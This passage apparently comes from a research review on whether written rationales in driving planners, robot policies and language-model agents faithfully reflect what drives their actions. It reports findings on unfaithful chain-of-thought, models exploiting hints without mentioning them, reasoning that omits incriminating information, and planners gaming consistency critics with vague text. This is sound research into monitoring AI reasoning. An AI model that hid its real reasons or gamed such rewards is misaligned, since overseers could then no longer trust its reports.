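The planner's manoeuvre followed from its justification 95.1% of the time, but fewer than half of its descriptions matched the image, and fewer than half of its paths did what the justification called for. Someone who read only the text would find it coherent and see no sign of either problem.

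If Gemini judged the pairs correctly, these failures are stronger evidence about faithfulness than the improvements that came with further training.

### Why the score can rise without a stronger link

Rewarding path accuracy raised the share that passed every check by 15.7 points, although this reward doesn't depend on the text. This is probably because a sensible path is more likely to match a sensible rationale. Similarly, Policy B's text and action in the cup example would agree more often if either became more accurate, even though its action never depends on its text.

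The model judge could raise the score in a similar way. It brings the rationale and the path closer to the same recorded drive, so they should agree more often even if neither influences the other.

The critic compares the text with the path directly, but the planner can raise its score by changing either one. It might plot a path that follows its justification, or learn to write a justification for the path it would have plotted anyway. The labelling instructions also count a justification as consistent with the path if it is too vague to make a specific claim about speed or movement, so a planner trained on those judgements could score better by writing "proceed with appropriate care". That would tell a passenger less than a wrong prediction of braking would.

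*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of reward design, concludes that a reward based only on generated text can't distinguish real reasoning from rationalisation after the fact. Foutter and colleagues' critic also receives the image and the path, but not the computation between them.

They tried two rewards that target that connection more directly. One measures how much the text raises the probability of the planner's own path:

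log p(a|o, z) − log p(a|o)

The other reward compares the path's probability given the planner's own text with its probability given text for different manoeuvres. Planners trained with these rewards passed all five checks 25.0% and 43.9% of the time, so neither beat the critic. But the checks measure consistency, while these rewards aim to make the path depend on the text. To find out whether the rewards worked, Foutter and colleagues would have needed to edit the trained planners' text and see whether the paths changed.

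The results also call for caution because Gemini wrote the rationales the planner imitated, labelled the examples the critic learned from, and scored the final results. The critic's 3.9-point lead over the model judge may come partly from learning Gemini's particular standards. People checked Gemini's labels on examples from before the reward training, but a planner trained to score well with the critic may produce new kinds of text that Gemini accepts and people wouldn't.

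The tests were also *open-loop*, meaning that the planner predicted a path for each recorded scene but never drove it. Small errors therefore could not lead the car into unfamiliar situations. Foutter and colleagues call testing in a driving simulator an important next step.

#### Five hazards out of 66

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to matter most in rare emergencies. They used Gemini to add a hazard, such as a fire in the road or a fallen cyclist, to 66 German scenes. The planner then generated a new rationale and path, and Gemini judged whether both were sensible responses to the hazard and consistent with each other.

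The critic-trained planner succeeded fully in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5 and 4.5% for both the planner trained with the model judge and the one trained for path accuracy alone. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but the difference is between five scenes and three, which could easily be chance.

The separate scores for text and path are more informative. The critic-trained planner's path reacted clearly in 21 scenes, but its text clearly identified the hazard and a suitable response in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the path reacted to a hazard that the text didn't properly account for. Some of those reactions may be random variation in the path, but any that aren't suggest that the planner was still using the bypass after training for consistency.

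### Checking agreement by rule

NVIDIA had already rewarded Alpamayo-R1 for consistency without a trained critic. A program converted the planned path into simple movements such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", extracted the intended behaviour from the rationale, and gave a reward of 1 if they matched and 0 if they didn't. Text that the program couldn't interpret also scored 0, which at least discourages some kinds of vagueness. *Alpamayo-R1* gives these results for a small version of the model:

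| Training | Quality of reasoning (0–5) | Consistency with path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reasoning quality rewarded | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Reasoning quality and consistency rewarded | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Safety rewarded as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, the rationales improved by almost half on the grader's scale but matched the driving less often. A company that inspected only the text would think the model had become more transparent. Adding the consistency reward fixed the mismatch and made the paths more accurate, but close encounters fell substantially only with a separate safety reward.

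Several driving models from 2026 use similar rules. *WorkDrive* (2026) describes a model for roadworks whose reward compares the declared manoeuvre with the curve of the path. The reward multiplies the resulting score by a format score and includes nothing for choosing the right path. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) uses a rule-based validator to compare fields in the reasoning with the chosen manoeuvre. In *STEER* (2026), the model can skip its reasoning, and the consistency reward applies only when it writes some.

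#### Does Alpamayo use its text more?

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning had changed how Alpamayo computes its path. The researchers compared the released Alpamayo-R1, trained only by imitation, with Alpamayo 1.5. They edited each model's rationale in several ways and measured how far the path moved, subtracting the movement caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also measured how far it moved when they blanked the cameras.

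Alpamayo 1.5 responded to all three edits that changed the meaning, with shifts 14% to 19% as large as those from blanking the cameras. On the same scale, Alpamayo-R1 shifted by about 15% for one of the edits, a rewritten decision, but by only 2% to 3% for the other two. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of the two models, which also couldn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the newer model's other improvements.

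When unedited rationales mentioned going left or right, Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. Alpamayo-R1's path did so in 59 of 121.

This result may be less alarming than it seems. The printed Alpamayo examples describe small nudges around obstacles, and a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can follow its rationale exactly and still end up to the left of where it started. A fairer test would compare the car's path with the centre of the lane.

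AutoVLA, another driving model, went to the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes. But compared with paraphrasing its decision, replacing it with one from a different scene moved the path by only about a centimetre more, while deleting the text moved it by 45 centimetres more. AutoVLA would do well on a check that its words match its direction, although its path barely responds to what the words mean.

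Manalu and colleagues also ran a realistic version of the fallen-tree test. They erased from the camera images the object a model had cited as its reason, then had the model write a new rationale. The new rationales never cited the missing object, which is encouraging, although a model could do this just by describing the new image correctly. The model's path didn't always follow the new rationale.

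### Changing only the action

*From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) introduces CoRAct, a training method for robot arms that avoids the risk of improving only the text. The policy writes how far its gripper should move and turn, whether it should open or close, and where in the image it should end up. Zhang and colleagues then freeze the parts that write this text and generate movements, and train a small network that selects the random starting point for each movement.

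For each situation, the network generates a movement from each of eight starting points. It is rewarded when the movement matches the one described in the text and when a predicted image of the outcome shows the gripper in the right place. The text can't change to fit the movement, so any improvement in agreement has to come from the movement.

After this training, the gripper's open or closed state matched the text 91.8% of the time, up from 69.8%. The position mismatch fell from 0.401 to 0.171 centimetres. The success rate rose from 47.5% to 51.8% on VLABench and from 73.5% to 75.5% on RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark.

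During training, however, the text came from the demonstrator's recorded movements, so following it was the same as copying the demonstrator. Some of the gain may therefore be better imitation.

A second test addresses this by having GPT-5.6 Sol correct the policy's text while it works:

| | Inserting a flower | Handling a chemistry tube |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, no consistency training | 24% | 22% |
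| Consistency training only | 26% | 30% |
| Correction only | 52% | 40% |
| Both | 66% | 52% |

Corrections helped on both tasks, and the policy trained for consistency reached higher success rates with them. Operators would want this result, but each success rate comes from about 50 attempts, so the extra benefit of the training is uncertain. The interpretability is also limited, because the text contains movements and positions but no reasons. Zhang and colleagues leave subgoals and longer plans to future work.

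### Changing how the model reaches its answer

Researchers who work on language models have tried to strengthen both links, from the input to the reasoning and from the reasoning to the answer. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward reasoning that helps a second model predict how the first will answer when the question changes. Similarly, a good explanation of why a car changed lanes around a fallen tree would let a reader predict that the car would stay in its lane if the tree were gone. Unlike the five consistency checks, this method rewards explanations for showing what the decision depends on. But the improvements didn't carry over from cues that push the model towards an answer to cues that push it away from one.

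*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) and *CASE* (2026) alter the model's access to information. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* changes the structure of training rather than the reward, and finds that shortcuts then show up more often in the reasoning. *CASE* combines training with a mask that blocks the model's direct access to the instruction when it answers, so it has to rely on its reasoning.

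A mask like this blocks the most obvious bypass, but the answer could still draw on the instruction through the model's internal record of each word, which can hold information that the word itself doesn't convey. A driving model also needs the image to plot its path, so designers might mask the image only while the model chooses a manoeuvre. The path could then depart from that manoeuvre.

A third approach uses the model's internal state as evidence. *Drop the Act* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads this state, to detect when a model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it were undecided. Using the probe to filter rewards reduced such writing by between 11% and 100% across four domains.

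For robots, a probe would have to track the movement as well as the words. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) studied a robot policy that generates its written plan and its actions with the same network. Editing the internal representation that predicts what the policy will write changed the side named in 88% of the plans that mentioned a side, but it didn't redirect any of 35 reaches.

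## Language-model agents that write a thought before each step

The experiments on robots and cars mostly test whether the text affects the action, and few test whether the text describes what influenced the agent. That question is easier to study with language models, because a researcher can introduce a known influence by adding a sentence to the prompt. Language models also run agents that search the web, edit code or use websites, and that write a thought before each step.

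### Thoughts, actions and observations

An agent asked when a film's director was born might write that it first needs the director's name, then enter a search query. A program runs the search and returns the results, called an observation, and the agent writes its next thought. ReAct (2022) got language models to work this way by putting a few examples in the prompt, without any training. FireAct (2023) fine-tuned models on records of this process, called trajectories.

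*MiroThinker* (2025), which describes an agent for online research, uses the same kind of imitation as its first stage of training. The model learns to predict the expert's thought T and action A at each step, given the task x and everything that has happened so far, h:

loss = −Σ log p(T, A | x, h)

This is essentially Hu and Clune's loss applied to a language model, and it leaves the same bypass open.

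The MiroThinker team found that trajectories from leading models often contained repetition and invalid tool calls, so they filtered and repaired the data. Like the filter Hu and Clune proposed, this filtering and repair wouldn't catch a reason that sounds sensible but is false.

Other teams rewrite the thoughts afterwards. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet each action in turn and asks for a thought that explains why the action is reasonable. *Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (2026) warns that a model can learn "the surface form" of a thought followed by a command without learning to reason strategically, so it has Claude Sonnet 4.5 split each thought into a summary of the feedback, a purpose and the operation. But Claude already has the action when it writes the purpose, as with the computer-use recordings.

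### What the thoughts add

In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) measured how much this text helps. They built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different eras of the web. A teacher agent, guided by plans that people had refined, completed tasks on these sites while writing thoughts, plans and notes to remember. Ishmam and Marino then trained a four-billion-parameter model by behavioural cloning on different parts of the teacher's text. The table gives its success on one design.

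| Text in the training data, besides actions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Thoughts | 25.9% |
| Notes | 25.2% |
| Plans | 29.5% |
| Thoughts and notes | 30.7% |
| Thoughts and plans | 32.4% |
| Notes and plans | 35.9% |
| All three | 38.5% |

Adding thoughts always raises success, by 2.6 to 5.5 percentage points, but adding plans raises it more, by 6.2 to 10.7. The size of the benefit from thoughts is uncertain because each design has only about 100 test tasks, and in a separate comparison on the same design, thoughts raised success much more, from 16.5% to 32.7%. Every agent could write thoughts, plans and notes during the test, which may have put the agents trained on actions alone at a disadvantage.

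A version of the model that already wrote long thoughts did not benefit from imitation. Across all six designs, it succeeded 28.8% of the time before training, 12.6% after copying actions alone, and 27.4% after copying everything. Ishmam and Marino suspect that the teacher's way of reasoning didn't suit it. They also report that the most striking failure, in both trained and untrained agents, was taking an action that didn't match the text before it, so training on thoughts did not guarantee that an agent's thoughts and actions would be consistent.

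Two other studies changed what a trained agent could write or reread, rather than how it was trained. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026), removing the agent's private scratchpad lowered its score by about six points on a set of 400 visual puzzles. The test doesn't show how much of that drop came from losing the thoughts themselves and how much from losing the extra computation. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026), deleting all past thoughts from the agent's input raised its average reward from 0.627 to 0.718 on 80 office, coding, security and web tasks. An agent may benefit from writing a thought without needing to reread it later.

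### The right calculation and the wrong button

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) compared imitation with reinforcement learning on a simple gambling task. The agent has 50 presses to divide among several buttons that give random rewards, and some buttons give more on average than others. A standard algorithm called UCB takes each button's average reward so far, adds a bonus that is larger for buttons it has rarely tried, and presses the button with the highest total.

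Researchers trained a language model to imitate UCB from 32,000 recorded games, with or without written rationales. Both versions did about as well as UCB, so the rationales didn't improve performance. But when the model learned by reinforcement without rationales, it barely reached the level it had achieved with them before this training.

A likely reason is that imitation supplies the right button at every step, so the network can learn to compute internally which one to press. In reinforcement learning, the agent must find good actions by trying them, and Schmied and colleagues describe the written reasoning as an important source of exploration.

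They also tested how well a larger model, Gemma2 27B, acts on its own reasoning. Without training it on the task, they asked it to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the totals and then press a button. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. When they did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, so anyone predicting its behaviour from its calculations would usually have been wrong. In 58% of those cases, it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

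### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

A mismatch like this is easy to see, but agreement between the text and the action doesn't show that the text produced the action. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) developed four tests for this problem that later researchers have widely adapted. They ran most of the tests on a 175-billion-parameter language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model usually wrote three to six sentences of reasoning before answering multiple-choice questions.

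To test whether the model had already reached its answer, the researchers removed the later sentences of its text and asked for an answer immediately. If the answer stays the same, the removed sentences probably didn't produce it, although they might still describe the model's reasons correctly.

*Inserting a mistake* into the model's reasoning tests whether the content affects its answer. In one example, the mistake changed 24% of a group of television owners to 20%. The model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%, and since 6% wasn't one of the choices, it picked 4.67%. A changed answer is good evidence that the model uses its text, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model continues writing after the mistake and may correct it.

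Paraphrasing the text tests whether its exact wording carries information that a human reader would miss. Replacing the text with filler (rows of dots) tests whether extra computation alone explains the benefit.

The table gives results for four of the eight sets of questions. The two middle columns show roughly the share of edits that changed the answer, averaged over different places in the text.

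| Questions | Cut short | Mistake inserted | Accuracy without and with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| Easy science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

The model's answers depended on its written reasoning for algebra questions, but almost not at all for easy science questions. On the logic questions, the reasoning often affected the answer without making the model more accurate, so Lanham and colleagues conclude that reasoning may be faithful even when it doesn't improve performance. Paraphrasing the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, and filler text gave no benefit.

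The result for filler no longer holds for every model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests of a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and trained partly by reinforcement learning. With no written reasoning allowed, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised the model's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. Filler made no difference on several other benchmarks and lowered the score on one. Some of the benefit of written reasoning may therefore come from the extra computation, regardless of what is written.

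All four tests examine the link from the text to the answer, so they can't show why the model wrote that text.

### Planting a hint

Anthropic tested this other link in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer suggested by the user or left in the question's metadata. If the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned it:

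acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose text mentions the hint / all answers changed by the hint

Both models in the experiment had learned to reason through reinforcement learning. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it. Further reinforcement learning for correct answers raised these rates only modestly before they levelled off. When models learned to exploit hints to earn reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

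These results are for older models. Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models with openly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across models, the rate was lowest for hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) and next lowest for a user's suggestion (53.9%).

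A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. But all 12 models were trained with some reinforcement learning, and only four are also listed as having supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't show what imitation alone would do. The rate also depends on the scoring method. In earlier work, Young applied three methods to the same responses, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points.

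Results for the leading commercial models are less detailed. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what developers publish and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's audits still detect unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in more powerful models. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, even though it behaves better overall.

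*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because the answer may still depend on that reasoning. The researchers took cases that the hint test had classed as unfaithful and replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, they counted the original reasoning as faithful.

That is a reasonable test of whether the text affects the answer, but it doesn't address the original objection. A user's suggestion could lead a model to write a one-sided argument and then follow that argument. The text would control the answer but would not show why the model wrote it. That omission is the main problem for someone trying to find out what influenced an agent.

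Incomplete explanations can still be informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the best models' explanations of their own behaviour corrected about a third of the wrong predictions that other models made about it.

A high score doesn't show that the text is faithful, either. *RFEval* (2026) gave existing reasoning models text that argued for a wrong answer and checked whether their answers followed it. It found no reliable relationship between a model's accuracy and its faithfulness (a correlation of 0.09, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.31). *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) used a different measure and also found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and wrong answers.

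The robot and driving studies mostly edit the rationale or remove an object it already names, so they can miss an influence the rationale never mentions, like the dashboard light in the braking example.

### Following the reasoning from another decision

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied both the text and the internal state of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, as it acted on a 9 × 9 grid. The model received the grid as text and had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers didn't train it for the task, and Young lists reinforcement learning as the training method of the larger model in the same family.

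They wanted to know whether the agent makes poor moves because it misunderstands its situation or because it doesn't act on what it knows. They trained probes on the network's internal state to estimate what it represented about its position, the key and the door. They also inferred from the agent's moves how much it valued each possible state, written g. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value that the agent gives up by making move a instead of the best available move:

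gap = max E[g(state after move a′)] − E[g(state after a)]

The maximum is over all four possible moves a′, and E averages over the states that the probes consider possible.

Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap between the agent's moves and its estimated beliefs fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards. But the probes could read its exact position 13.1% of the time after reasoning, down from 34.8% before. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can improve how an agent uses information without producing a clearer picture of the grid.

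The measure is fairly weak, however. The inferred values predicted only 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The researchers also estimated the values separately for each stage, which could account for some of the fall.

Researchers interrupted the agent's reasoning at many points and forced it to choose a move, so they could track how its decision formed. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. When the agent later announced its move in the text, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The announcement therefore usually reports a choice already made, but earlier text could still have shaped that choice.

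#### The transplant test

To test whether the text shapes the choice, Okcu and colleagues paired 396 prompts with reasoning from a different decision that had led to another move. They cut the borrowed reasoning off at about 10%, 50% or 90% of its length and forced an immediate choice.

The agent gave the move associated with the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the cut, and gave its original move for that prompt only 0.13 to 0.17. It mostly followed the borrowed reasoning even though the correct grid was still in the input.

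This is stronger evidence than the agreement between an agent's own text and move, because the prompt and the text favour different moves. But it doesn't show which part of the text matters. Every decision used the same layout, so the borrowed reasoning might influence the move by misstating the agent's position, by arguing for a particular route, or both. The strong effect at the 10% cut is also surprising, since in ordinary reasoning the agent gives its eventual move a probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the text.

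A simpler edit, adding one sentence stating that the agent's second choice was correct, was often enough to make it switch. The agent switched every time when it gave its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 0.95. With a neutral sentence, it switched in 9.6% of cases overall. An operator could therefore steer this agent easily, but it could be misled just as easily by a mistaken sentence with no argument behind it.

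In both tests, the agent had to choose immediately. If it had been allowed to keep writing, it might have noticed that the text didn't match the grid. The results therefore show that the text influences the agent's preference at that moment, but not that it would always determine the final move.

Editing the network's internal state had much less effect. Adding a pattern associated with a chosen move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random pattern. Replacing the whole internal state over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced it in 20.8% of cases. Like the earlier results from editing robot rationales, these concern only the link from text to action.

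### Does training on rationales make them more faithful?

Few studies have fine-tuned a model and measured how faithful its written reasoning was afterwards. *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2024) used versions of Lanham and colleagues' tests and found that faithfulness changed more in Llama-3-8B than in the more capable GPT-4.

*On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a more direct attempt, which trained models to imitate explanations that scored well on faithfulness. Some ways of selecting examples helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Llama-3-8B was less faithful than a baseline after training. On a set of questions about common misconceptions, faithfulness improved but accuracy fell by about 20%. Training on the most faithful explanations gave better trade-offs between faithfulness and accuracy, particularly when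 those explanations also led to correct answers.

These are old models and the results are mixed, but they do show that imitating faithful examples doesn't reliably produce a faithful model.

Reinforcement learning affects the text differently. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out that reasoning models are usually rewarded for their final answer, so training shapes the reasoning only through its contribution to that answer. This puts less pressure on the text to look good, and it may include things the model has learned to keep out of its answers. They warn that training the reasoning directly, for example to follow a certain style, could make it less faithful.

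Imitation learning also shapes the rationales directly, because the loss covers every word. If Korbak and colleagues' concern extends to imitation, agents trained to copy written reasons may produce less faithful reasoning than agents that develop their own through reinforcement learning. The hint experiments show that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. A fair comparison would train three copies of one agent, one to imitate accurate thoughts, one to imitate thoughts written to fit the actions, and one by reinforcement learning alone. All three would then take the same hint test.

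### When the reasoning has to be on the page

Korbak and colleagues also give a reason to expect some text to matter whatever the training method. It concerns the transformer, the type of network used in nearly all leading language models.

A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, from bottom to top. Information can move up through the layers and across to later tokens, but not back down. To use a result computed near the top in another long calculation, the network has to write it out as a token, which then enters at the bottom. The network must therefore use the text as working memory for any task that needs more sequential steps than the layers allow.

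An agent may think in writing because it can't do the task otherwise, or merely because it picked up the tendency in training. Such a tendency might disappear with further training.

Even if a model needs to write out its reasoning to complete a task, the text may not be faithful. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could give words meanings that people can't decode, or write down only part of its reasoning. They expect models to keep using words much as people do because the models learned from human writing. But swapped search traces helped some models solve mazes even though the traces described the wrong maze, so text that helps a model may not describe its reasoning accurately.

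Newer models need written reasoning for fewer tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person. It estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person between 15 and 40 minutes. For the earlier GPT-5.5, the figure is about three minutes.

That estimate is rough. Astra scored nearly 100% on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary, longer benchmarks and assumed it would fail them all. Without this assumption, the estimate was 2.5 hours. Results for individual benchmarks also ranged from 15 seconds for one number puzzle to 2.6 hours for a monitoring task.

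Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra passes information through some of its layers repeatedly. OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the reports are true, Astra could do more reasoning before writing anything than an ordinary transformer can.

#### Fast movements

The argument from necessity gives little reason to expect a robot's movements to depend on the words it writes. To move towards a visible cup, a policy has to turn an image into a direction, and one pass through the network may be enough for that. The policy also doesn't need to write down intermediate results that it can see. For example, once the gripper has closed on the cup, the next image shows the cup in the gripper.

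The robot experiments fit this account. Chen and colleagues' dropout policy and DeepThinkVLA both did well on simulated tasks without any text. Lanham and colleagues' results also fit it. On seven of their eight sets of questions, writing reasoning first changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's, and models relied less on the text for easier addition problems. As robot policies improve, they may depend less on their rationales for the same movements.

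But an agent can follow text that it doesn't need. Li Auto's navigation model was about as accurate without rationales as with them, yet when it wrote a rationale before deciding, a false one ruined its decisions. Imitation had taught it to use the text, just as training on UCB's choices had taught Schmied and colleagues' model to do without it. So a rationale for a simple movement may control the action in one policy and have no effect in another, and we can't tell which from the difficulty of the task.

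It is more plausible that a policy needs written reasoning for slower decisions, such as working out the order in which to move a pile of blocks. A researcher could test this by adding blocks until a policy without text begins to fail, then editing the rationales of a policy that still succeeds. If Korbak and colleagues' argument applies to robots, those edits should change the policy's choice of block more often as the puzzle gets longer, but still have little effect on how the arm reaches for each block.
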